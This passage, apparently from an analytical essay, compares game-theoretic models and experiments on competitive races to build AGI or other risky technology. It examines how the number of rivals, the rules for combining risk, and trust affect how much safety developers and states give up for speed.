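| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

The risk is still highest with two competitors, but by a smaller margin than the formula implies. In the more decisive contest, going from two competitors to ten actually reduces the risk by about a sixth, whereas the formula gives a reduction of half.

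The formula is badly wrong for much larger numbers of players, because adding players weakens the incentive to edge ahead much more than the incentive to leap ahead. With a thousand players and α = 30, it gives a risk of 0.3 percent, but any player could then loosen by a third and have about an 86 percent chance of beating all the others together. The lowest risk at which nobody wants to do this is 19 percent.

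Two players remain the worst case here because both start on the steepest part of the S-shaped curve. A player in a race of ten has to get through the flat part first, so its average gain over a large step never quite matches the average gain over a small step for a player in a race of two. When π is at most 0.5, the same reasoning applies to every risk curve along which the survival elasticity never falls.

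Polborn's general claim can fail when π is close to 1. One example is π = 1 and α = 2 with the flat survival curve (1 + x)^(−0.35). A is one third for both two and three players, so by his formula they should stop at the same level. Two players can stop at x = 20, where the risk is 65.5 percent. Three cannot stop before about x = 32, where the risk is 70.7 percent, because at any lower level one of them would gain by loosening by about another quarter. This is an extreme case, and few real races would fit it, but it shows that "two is worst" is a good rule for small prizes and not a theorem for every π up to 1.

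The benefit of adding a third player is also small enough to be outweighed if that player is slightly more eager to win than the others. Polborn's claim assumes that the highest π stays fixed. If two players value winning at 0.1 and a third joins who values it at more than 0.111, the formula gives a higher risk than before.

### When firms divide their resources

Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year later with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. In their model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), resources spent on speed make a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Resources spent on safety lower the risk of "doom" but delay arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, ends in doom.

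When a fixed pool of chips and engineers is split among more firms, the industry's structure changes but its size does not. According to UChicago Harris (2026), each firm in a more crowded market puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole therefore devotes fewer resources to safety.

They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms still race. A calculation in Polborn's earlier terms shows how this can be rational. Suppose that π is 0.5 and AGI carries a 40 percent risk of doom. A firm that achieves it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it would rather that nobody did. But if a rival achieves it instead, the firm gets nothing from survival and faces the same risk, so its expected value falls to −0.4.

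A lone firm in this position would stop. But the more rivals a firm has, the less its withdrawal helps prevent the outcome it fears. Dziuda and her co-authors think this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn publicly about the danger while investing billions in the technology. It would also explain why they might sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry.

The expected value of being first is negative when the risk exceeds π / (1 + π), the same limit as for a choice like Compton's. This limit is one third in the example and 9.1 percent when π is 0.1. By that measure, the prize in Polborn's decisive contest with α = 30 already has negative expected value with two players. Adding rivals lowers the risk, but even a thousand would leave it at twice the limit.

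In the later model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can do more safety work while also progressing faster. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. One plausible reason is that a firm that expects to benefit from AGI wants to protect that benefit, while a firm that races only because its rivals will not stop has more use for speed. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market, which is partly why the authors also consider consolidation and public entry.

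These results also help analyze the entry of a newcomer that brings its own resources, a case the fixed pool leaves out. One can treat the entry as two steps. First, the existing pool is spread over one more firm, which raises the risk of doom. Then every firm grows back to its original size. If the market is still below the critical size, the second step lowers the risk, so entry could raise or lower the risk overall. If the market is above the critical size, both steps raise the risk.

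### Whose step raises the shared risk

The two models differ in several ways, but one difference is enough to reverse the effect of N. In Polborn's model, a player that moves ahead of the others raises the shared risk by as much as if everyone had moved with it. Suppose instead that every player contributes its own part of the risk and the parts add up. When one of N equal players loosens by 1 percent, the survival probability then falls by only ε/N percent. The player stops when A equals ε/N, which is the same as

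NA = (N − 1)απ / (N + π) = ε.

Each new rival reduces A in most of the cases above, but NA rises with every player, whatever π is. The table applies both rules to a contest like North and South's, with π = 0.5, α = 2, a risk that grows with the square of looseness, and no binding maximum:

| Players | Total risk if the loosest player decides | Total risk if the parts add up | Each player's part |
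|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 30.0% | 3.0% |

When each player's risk adds to the total, players are much more careful in a race of ten than in a race of two, but the total risk is still nearly twice as high. Someone who looked only at how individual players behave would think that competition had made the industry safer.

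The third column can also describe a fixed pool in which the risk equals the share of the industry's resources that goes into speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. Two firms then put 16.7 percent of their resources into speed, three put in 22.2 percent, and ten put in 30 percent. This model is much cruder than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and it has no critical market size. But it produces the same shift towards speed, because a firm that moves money out of safety gets the whole advantage in the contest and weakens only a small part of the industry's protection.

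Gan models laboratories that each have their own computing power, and counts their hazard in two ways. In the first, each of N laboratories contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard, and adding laboratories always strengthens the incentive to race. Oddly, this also means that adding a fourth laboratory makes each of the first three less dangerous. Gan uses this method to isolate the strategic effect of competition, not to estimate how much physical danger another laboratory would add.

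In the second, each laboratory's hazard stays the same however many others there are. The incentive from the contest is then proportional to the same fraction as A, and with a prize worth three times a laboratory's other value, it peaks at three laboratories. This agrees with Polborn's algebra, in which a π between 1 and 5 makes three the worst number. Each laboratory may slow down as others join, but total risk rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five, because the added source of danger outweighs any extra care. He presents this as a numerical finding that might not hold for other parameter values.

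Polborn's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only the loosest player matters. For π = 0.1, adding a third player reduces A by about 10 percent. If it also reduced the share of the risk that each player controls by more than that, the risk would rise instead of falling. When the players' contributions to the risk add up, each player's share falls from a half to a third, a reduction of about 33 percent.

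Real technologies probably lie between the two rules. Developers whose systems work in nearly the same way may well share a threshold, so a second system at the same level adds little danger. If their designs differ, each may have its own threshold, and every additional design adds another chance of crossing one. Polborn concludes that a diversity of actors does not necessarily harm safety. His argument is strongest when many actors use similar technologies.

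## Whose caution decides the risk

In Polborn's model, the least cautious player determines the shared risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model counts only the winner's precautions, and Gan's adds up the hazards from all players. How a player benefits from being careful depends on which of these rules applies.

A similar choice arises in the economics of public goods. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines how hard several people will work to keep a shared computer system running, and compares them to the builders of a city wall. If protection depends on the builders' combined effort, the builder with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work. If attackers will go for the lowest point, protection depends on the least effort, so the builders match each other, at any level up to the one preferred by the builder with the least to gain relative to the cost. If there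 are several walls and only the highest counts, one builder again does all the work.

A lazy builder saves only his own labour, whereas a careless competitor also gains on its rivals. None of Varian's cases fits a race in which only the winner's safety counts. The risk in such a race depends on one player, just as it does when only the highest wall matters. But the winner of the race tends to be a player that neglected safety, while the highest wall is built by whoever worked hardest.

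### One race under three rules

The calculations below apply each rule to the race between North and South, again with α = 2, π = 0.5 and F(x) = 0.05x². They are not in the papers.

Suppose that only the winner puts its technology to use. If both states are at the same level and North loosens by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, as it does under Polborn's rule. But the extra danger now matters only if North wins, because otherwise South's technology decides whether there is a catastrophe. North therefore bears the cost of its own looseness only half the time. With N equal players, the survival elasticity at which they stop is

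(N − 1)απ / [N(1 + π)].

For North and South this is one third, compared with an A of 0.2, and the equilibrium risk is 14.3 percent.

For the third rule, let each state contribute half of F at its own level. The table also shows what happens if South comes to care much less about winning, so that its π falls to 0.1:

| Who sets the risk | Equilibrium risk, both with π = 0.5 | Equilibrium risk, South with π = 0.1 |
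|---|---|---|
| The loosest player | Any level from 9.1% to 20% | Any level from 9.1% to 20% |
| The winner | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Both players | 16.7% | 7.1% |

Under the weakest-link rule, the states always choose equal levels, and South's change in preferences has no effect. Under each of the other two rules, there is a single equilibrium, because tightening always removes some risk and the payoff has no kink. Maximal recklessness is not an equilibrium, since either state would gain by being more cautious. Under these rules, the states choose equal levels only if they are alike. When South's π is 0.1, South is tighter than North and wins less often, about 40 percent of the time under the winner-only rule and 21 percent when both contribute.

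If South halves its looseness from the least risky equilibrium level while North's stays fixed, South's chance of winning falls to 20 percent under every rule. The shared risk stays at 9.1 percent if the loosest player decides the risk. It falls from 14.3 to 12.1 percent if the winner decides, and from 16.7 to 10.4 percent if both contribute.

Under the winner-only rule, South can also be too careful. The shared risk is lowest, at 11.8 percent, when South's looseness is about 64 percent of North's. If South tightens further, it wins so rarely that its precautions have little effect, and the risk rises back towards 14.3 percent.

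### The winner-only race

The best-known model of this kind predates Polborn's and comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A journal version followed in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first true artificial intelligence. As Polborn notes, it assumes that the other teams stop once one succeeds, whereas all the players in his own model end up with a product to compete with.

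The set-up resembles the later model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, except that luck doesn't affect who wins once the teams' capabilities and safety levels are set. Each of N teams has a *capability*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level S from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *score*, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − S, in which case every team gets 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − E, where E is the teams' enmity.

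The larger the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 5, that seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if μ is 0.5, it outweighs any difference in skill.

Suppose two teams, North and South, are racing with μ = 0.5 and E = 0.5. North's capability is 0.45 and South's is 0.35, so North leads by 0.1. In the first case, both teams know both capabilities, and a tie goes to the more capable team.

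North can choose a safety level up to 0.1 higher than South's and still win. If North wins with safety S, South's payoff is 0.5S. To win instead, South must go just below S − 0.1, for a payoff of almost S − 0.1. The two payoffs are equal at S = 0.2, and if North were any safer, South would gain by undercutting it. So North settles at 0.2 and South at 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. North's level is its lead divided by enmity, Δ/E, as in the winner-take-all limit of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

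This is the safest of a range of equilibria. North could also be at 0.15 and South at 0.05, or North at 0.1 and South at 0, and neither could gain by moving alone. Armstrong and colleagues report only the safest, and there is a good argument for doing so. When South is at 0.05, it keeps North's safety level down, but it has no good reason to stay there because losing is worth 0.075 to it and winning only 0.05.

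Now suppose that neither team knows any capabilities, not even its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in N chance of winning. A small cut of size δ raises that chance by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ES. The cut also costs the team δ whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/N. The gain and the cost balance at

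S = μ / (EN),

up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is 0.5. Larger cuts do not pay either, so the formula does not have the trouble with big steps that Polborn's has.

If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of c / (EN − E + 1), again capped at 1. North chooses 0.3 and South about 0.23. The chance of disaster in this race is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, 70 percent if each team knows only its own, and 80 percent if all capabilities are public.

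Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the chance of disaster with an enmity of 0.5 is as follows:

| What teams know | μ = 0.5, two teams | μ = 0.5, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 78% | 86% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on μ. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. This very quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is much more common than every team being weak.

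Extra teams raise the risk in most of the table. With public information, they shrink the expected gap between the two best teams. With no information, they make each team less likely to win, so a team loses less by being reckless. The exception is private information with a high μ, where five teams are safer than two because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to be cautious.

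Polborn found that adding rivals to a pair usually lowers the risk when prizes are small. Much of the disagreement about the effect of adding rivals comes from the rule for how players' choices produce risk. In the winner-only version of his race, the stopping point contains (N − 1)/N, which rises with each new player for any π. Without a maximum, ten states like North and South would face a risk of 23 percent under the winner-only rule, 4 percent if the least cautious state sets the risk, and 30 percent if the states' contributions add up.

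*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge to give away part of the winnings. The pledge works like a reduction in enmity.

### What a laggard can do

South never wins the public-information race, so its precautions never prevent a disaster directly. They matter because they determine how safe North can be and still win. If South could bind itself to total safety, North could also be totally safe and still win, and there would be no risk. But if South were not bound, it would respond to a totally safe North by cutting its own safety to just under 0.9, which would let it win and raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9.

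The temptation to undercut a cautious rival depends on the lead and on enmity. With a lead of 0.5 or more, South would gain nothing by undercutting a totally safe North. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result for states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

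Some evidence suggests that people who fall behind become less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

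The experiment's planned tests found no effects. Participants were about as reckless at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in the later, unplanned analyses was imitation, since the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. After a round in which both had played safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe choice. This result is weak, because it is only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

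The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so a loser had no reason to care how careful the winner was. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how the race to win encourages risk-taking, but not about how fear of a shared disaster affects it.

### When every developer adds danger

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares two of the rules within one model. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, which is the Tullock formula with an exponent of 1. Doubling the computing power used for performance multiplies performance by 2^b, and doubling the amount used for safety multiplies the odds that the developer causes no disaster by 2^a. A 1 percent rise in performance lowers those odds by θ percent.

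In the main version of the model, each developer may independently cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of the developers' individual chances of not causing one. If two developers are each 90 percent safe, that chance is 81 percent. In the alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is 90 percent.

Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more of both performance and safety, but it makes disaster less likely only if θ is less than a/b. The same condition applies under both rules when the developers are identical. If both double their spending on performance and on safety, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(a − θb). With a = b = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, that factor is 1.19, and the joint safety of 81 percent would rise to about 84 percent. With θ = 1.5, the factor is 0.84, and joint safety would fall to 78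 percent. The price of computing power therefore matters less than how quickly the work of making a system safe grows with its abilities, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate.

The rule for combining risk matters more when the developers differ. Suppose a careful developer is 90 percent safe, a careless one is 50 percent safe, and the careful one has a 40 percent chance of winning. If only the winner can cause a disaster, overall safety is 66 percent. Raising the careful developer's chance of winning to 80 percent raises overall safety to 82 percent. If both can cause a disaster, overall safety is 45 percent whoever wins.

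Jensen and colleagues ask which developer should get cheaper computing power. Their careful developer is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is sufficiently easier, helping the careful developer is always the better choice when only the winner can cause a disaster. It is not always better when both can, because the careless developer remains dangerous even if it loses.

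If the two developers differ only a little, helping the more careful one can backfire even under the winner-only rule. If one developer is more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to help its rival. Once comfortably ahead, the rival can spend more on safety, and the careful developer will not cut as many corners to catch up. These findings come from computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values, not from proofs.

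### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a winner-only model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that could build an artificial superintelligence. Each state can either pause, which makes its technology completely safe, or race, which gives a safety level S of 0.85. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent.

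The contest is logistic, which is the difference form for two players. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures luck, or how loosely the result follows capability. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but someone always wins in this formula. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's lead grows by 1 − S. A σ of 0.1 is the same as a decisiveness k of 10.

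Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the *winner's advantage*. A catastrophe is worth −C to both. If W is 1, C is simply 1/π in Polborn's terms. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − S)/σ. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − S) − 1.

A state whose rival races will still pause if

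C ≥ qSW(e^B − 1) / (1 − S) − 1.

With no lead, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.59 and pause if it is above 8.9. In between, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues are therefore right that a moratorium need not go against a state's interests. A smaller advantage for the winner or more luck lowers both thresholds. Doubling σ reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

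When one state leads, the two states have different thresholds for pausing. A frontrunner that is 0.2 ahead pauses once C exceeds 1.35, regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard pauses only if C exceeds 3.56. Between these values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner still wins 62 percent of the time, and its pause cuts the risk from 15 percent to under 6 percent. If only the laggard paused, the risk would fall only to 14.6 percent.

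The figure of 0.85 is a rough choice. The surveys of researchers that the authors cite give a median of about 5 percent for extinction, and an older survey gives 31 percent for a bad or extremely bad outcome. The table recalculates the thresholds for evenly matched states across about that range:

| Risk if a racing state wins | Chance of winning if you alone pause | C needed to join a rival's pause | C needed to pause alone |
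|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 2.93 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 18% | 1.59 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.58 | 21.3 |

For any level of risk there is some C above which both states pause, so the paper's central claim does not depend on the value 0.85, although the thresholds do. A state with a π of 0.5, and so a C of 2, could join a pause if racing carried a 15 percent risk but not if it carried a 5 percent risk. A state with a π of 0.1 would pause even alone at a 15 percent risk, but not at 30 percent.

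In this model, a more dangerous race makes a state less willing to stop on its own, because lowering S makes racing riskier but also makes a racing state faster. If the speed advantage stayed as it is at S = 0.85 and only the danger changed, the threshold for pausing alone would fall from 32 at a 5 percent risk to 3.1 at a 30 percent risk.

The range of C in which only the frontrunner pauses is also sensitive to S. With a lead of 0.2, the range runs from about 0.5 to 5.9 if the risk is 5 percent, but it disappears if the risk is 30 percent.

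Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to open letters, new government institutes and opinion polls, including one in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. But such polls mostly show that people think a disaster is more likely, which lowers S in the model rather than raising C. In the paper's formulas, a lower S makes it easier to join a pause and harder to begin one.

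Having only two options also makes the moratorium look easier to sustain, because a state that must choose between a full pause and a full race cannot cheat slightly. If it could, the most tempting deviation from a joint pause would be a very small one, since the first cuts in safety increase the chance of winning most per unit of risk. With evenly matched states and σ = 0.1, C would have to be at least 4, instead of 1.59, to deter both states from such a cut. In Polborn's terms, π could be no higher than 0.25, compared with 0.63 in the two-option model.

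## Which equilibrium players reach

Rivals can hold back when the interior condition is met, but they may not. North and South have an equilibrium at every common level from 1.35 to 2, because a player who lowers its level alone removes no risk. The chance of catastrophe is 9 percent at 1.35 and 20 percent at 2. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose they consider only the two ends of the range. North's payoffs are then:

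| North's payoff | South at 1.35 | South at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North at 1.35 | 1.136 | 0.925 |
| North at 2 | 1.075 | 1.000 |

North does best by matching South, whichever level South chooses. Both would rather match at 1.35.

### Coordination game or prisoner's dilemma

A game like this, with several equilibria in which each player wants to do what the others do, is a *coordination game*. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected, so rivals need someone to enforce a promise of restraint. Rivals in a coordination game can keep such a promise without enforcement if each believes the others will keep it.

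Polborn's race is a coordination game whenever an interior equilibrium exists. When none exists, it resembles a prisoner's dilemma. For example, when α is 6, North and South both end up at 2. The likeness is imperfect because going straight to 2 is not always best. If South were at 1, North would choose about 1.4, and the two would reach 2 only by repeatedly overtaking each other.

Both readings appear in work on AI. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. Let V be the extra value of finishing first instead of second, and w the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, each loses K to the added danger. A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − w)V and loses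 K.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than K, and a coordination game, in which both countries can stay at the baseline, if K is larger. With V = 100 and w = 0.2, the gain is 30, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when K is 20 and a coordination game when K is 40. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games, because a country whose rival accelerates bears K whatever it does, and accelerating improves its odds. Maximal recklessness is an equilibrium in Polborn's model for the same reason.

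Abraham and colleagues leave open which game the United States and China are playing, despite their report's title. The answer depends on how both governments judge the risks and the advantage of being first.

Some critics of the prisoner's-dilemma reading calculate when a side would be wrong to break a mutual pause. If both sides pause, nobody builds the technology and each gets 0. A side that builds alone gets π if it succeeds and −1 if it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability p. Breaking the pause is then a mistake if p is above π / (1 + π), the same limit as for a choice like Compton's. The limit is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect this limit, because nobody can lose while both sides pause.

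This is correct, but a side that fears losing more still needs more trust in its rival before it pauses. Suppose that p is 20 percent, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the sides have even odds if both build, and only the winner's technology can cause the catastrophe. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44 percent sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent sure.

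In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the many catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a lead may not be enough to dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

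Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers give little support to restraint. If its rival holds back, a country does equally well by racing or holding back, and if its rival races, it does better by racing. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore favours racing. Their argument for restraint works only if a lone racer gets less than each country gets when neither races. They argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, which could create that difference. They are more convincing when they warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a country that starts to race gives its rival a reason to do the same.

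The two camps disagree mainly about the size of the danger and the prize. They also disagree about whether restraint means a full pause, which has no winner, or two cautious programmes, which still produce one.

### Reasons to expect the best equilibrium

North and South both prefer the least risky equilibrium, and would do so even if South cared much less than North about winning.

Polborn cites Hirshleifer's argument that the best equilibrium is a natural meeting point in weakest-link games. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) finds that people contribute more under the weakest-link rule. He uses this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since a community's survival may then depend on each person doing his duty.

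Polborn notes that if the players moved in sequence, only the best equilibrium would survive. Suppose North moves first and South sees its choice. If North chooses 1.35, South matches it. If North chooses a lower level, South overtakes it. If North chooses a higher level, South matches that too, and both face more risk for the same odds of winning. North therefore chooses 1.35. This only works if North cannot change its choice afterwards, and a laboratory that publishes strict limits can later loosen them.

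A promise made in advance is even weaker. Even if North intended to go to 2, it would want South to stay at 1.35, because North's payoff would then be 1.075 instead of 1.000. North would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, so South learns little from the promise.

### How one distrusted rival can be enough

In a two-player game like the one between North and South, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if a player who thinks the rival equally likely to make either choice does better by making that equilibrium's choice. Al-Ubaydli traces the term to its use by the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten in 1988. The risk-dominant equilibrium may not be the one with the highest payoffs.

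Compared with matching South, North loses 0.075 if it stays at 1.35 when South goes to 2, and 0.061 if it goes to 2 when South stays at 1.35. North should therefore stay at 1.35 only if it is at least 55 percent sure that South will too. This makes maximal recklessness risk-dominant, although both states would be better off if both chose 1.35.

In the RAND model, a country should stay at the baseline if its confidence that the other will too is at least (0.5 − w)V / K. If the gain, (0.5 − w)V, is 30 and K is 40, it needs to be 75 percent sure. With the same gain, mutual restraint becomes risk-dominant only when K is above 60, twice the level at which the prisoner's dilemma ends.

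Players with a continuous choice can respond to doubt by degrees. If North thought South had a 10 percent chance of going to 2 and would otherwise stay at 1.35, North would choose about 1.40. At 50 percent, it would choose about 1.74. South would then have a reason to match, and neither state could gain by going back alone. A temporary scare could therefore leave both states permanently looser.

With more players, each must trust all the others, because one reckless rival is enough to create the full risk. The table extends the example to more states, keeping π at 0.5. Each state chooses either 2 or the least risky equilibrium level for a race of that size, and considers its rivals equally trustworthy and their choices independent. Polborn's paper does not include the trust figures.

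| Players | Risk if all hold back | Trust needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 55% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 87% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 93% |

Adding competitors makes the best equilibrium safer, but also harder to reach. If the players don't reach it and go to 2 instead, the risk is 20 percent regardless of how many players there are.

### What happens in weakest-link experiments

The classic evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), in which groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds of a version of the minimum-effort game. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned $0.60, plus $0.20 for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus $0.10 for each unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose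 7 while another player chose 1 earned only $0.10.

In the first round, 31 percent of the players chose 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. But everyone's earnings depended on the lowest choice in their group, and players who had chosen more than the minimum lowered their choices. By the fourth round the minimum was 1 in all seven groups, and it stayed there.

Pairs who played together repeatedly did much better, and 12 of the 14 reached an effort of 7. The payoffs were the same, so the difference came from how many people each player had to rely on. Choosing 7 instead of 1 is worthwhile if a player is at least 50 percent sure that everyone else will choose 7. A player with one partner needs only 50 percent confidence in that partner, while a player with 15 others needs more than 95 percent confidence in each of them.

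Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to this kind of *strategic uncertainty*, or doubt about what others will do, which traditional ways of choosing among equilibria do not explain. The subjects knew the rules and payoffs. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that they were uncertain only about one another's choices.

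Later experiments found broadly the same effect of group size. Groups of three varied widely, and groups of six or more usually fell to the lowest effort level. The cost of effort also matters. In one of Goeree and Holt's experiments, pairs chose efforts between 110 and 170. Average effort ended near 159 when the cost of effort was low and near 126 when it was high. The equilibria were the same in both cases, so the difference could not have been predicted from them.

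Other researchers let one group member choose first while the rest watched, which is close to the sequence Polborn describes. Some groups did better, but effort stayed low in most groups. Economists who have surveyed the literature disagree about how general these coordination failures are, and some think they are the exception.

The experiments weaken the reassurance that Polborn's theory offers about having many competitors. As a rough illustration, suppose that pairs of states held back as often as the fixed pairs chose 7, and went to 2 otherwise. Their average risk would be about 11 percent. Ten states that always failed, as the large groups did, would face a 20 percent risk, although the risk in their best equilibrium is only 4 percent.

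The comparison is loose. The subjects were not competing for a prize, as states in a race are, so restraint is harder in a race than in the experiment. But low effort guaranteed the subjects $0.70, whereas a reckless state is never safe, and this may make restraint easier in a race.

### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han add competition with a two-player race, which 340 people completed. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, or 50 each if they tied. An unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in that round, whatever the opponent did. A player who suffered a setback lost everything. The probability of a setback was the treatment's maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option.

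The table below shows the expected totals for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows the share of people's choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 56% |
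| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent there is no dilemma, because being unsafe is always the better choice and both players gain from it. At 60 and 90 percent, the simplified game is a coordination game. To make playing safe worthwhile, a player needs to be 68 percent sure that the opponent will play safe when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 3 percent sure when it is 90 percent. People were not far safer at 90 percent, however, so trust was not all that mattered.

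Part of the reason is that players could mix safe and unsafe choices. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who is unsafe once against an opponent who is always safe wins by half a step. That player has a 10 percent chance of losing everything and an expected total of about 99 points instead of 59. Always being safe is therefore never an equilibrium once players can respond to each other, and small breaches are the most tempting, as they were in the moratorium model.

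People were still less cautious than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the opponent's last move, and start unsafe and then copy. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy, so both play safe throughout.

The higher rate of unsafe choices in the 10 percent treatment is weak evidence that people responded to risk at all. The researchers added that treatment after seeing the other results, and the difference is only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049). About 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced.

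People who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that early choices may create momentum, which would fit the idea that a race can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. But Al-Ubaydli warns that such patterns in coordination games can also arise because some players have lasting traits that draw them to the same choice every time, whatever happened before. The race data are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

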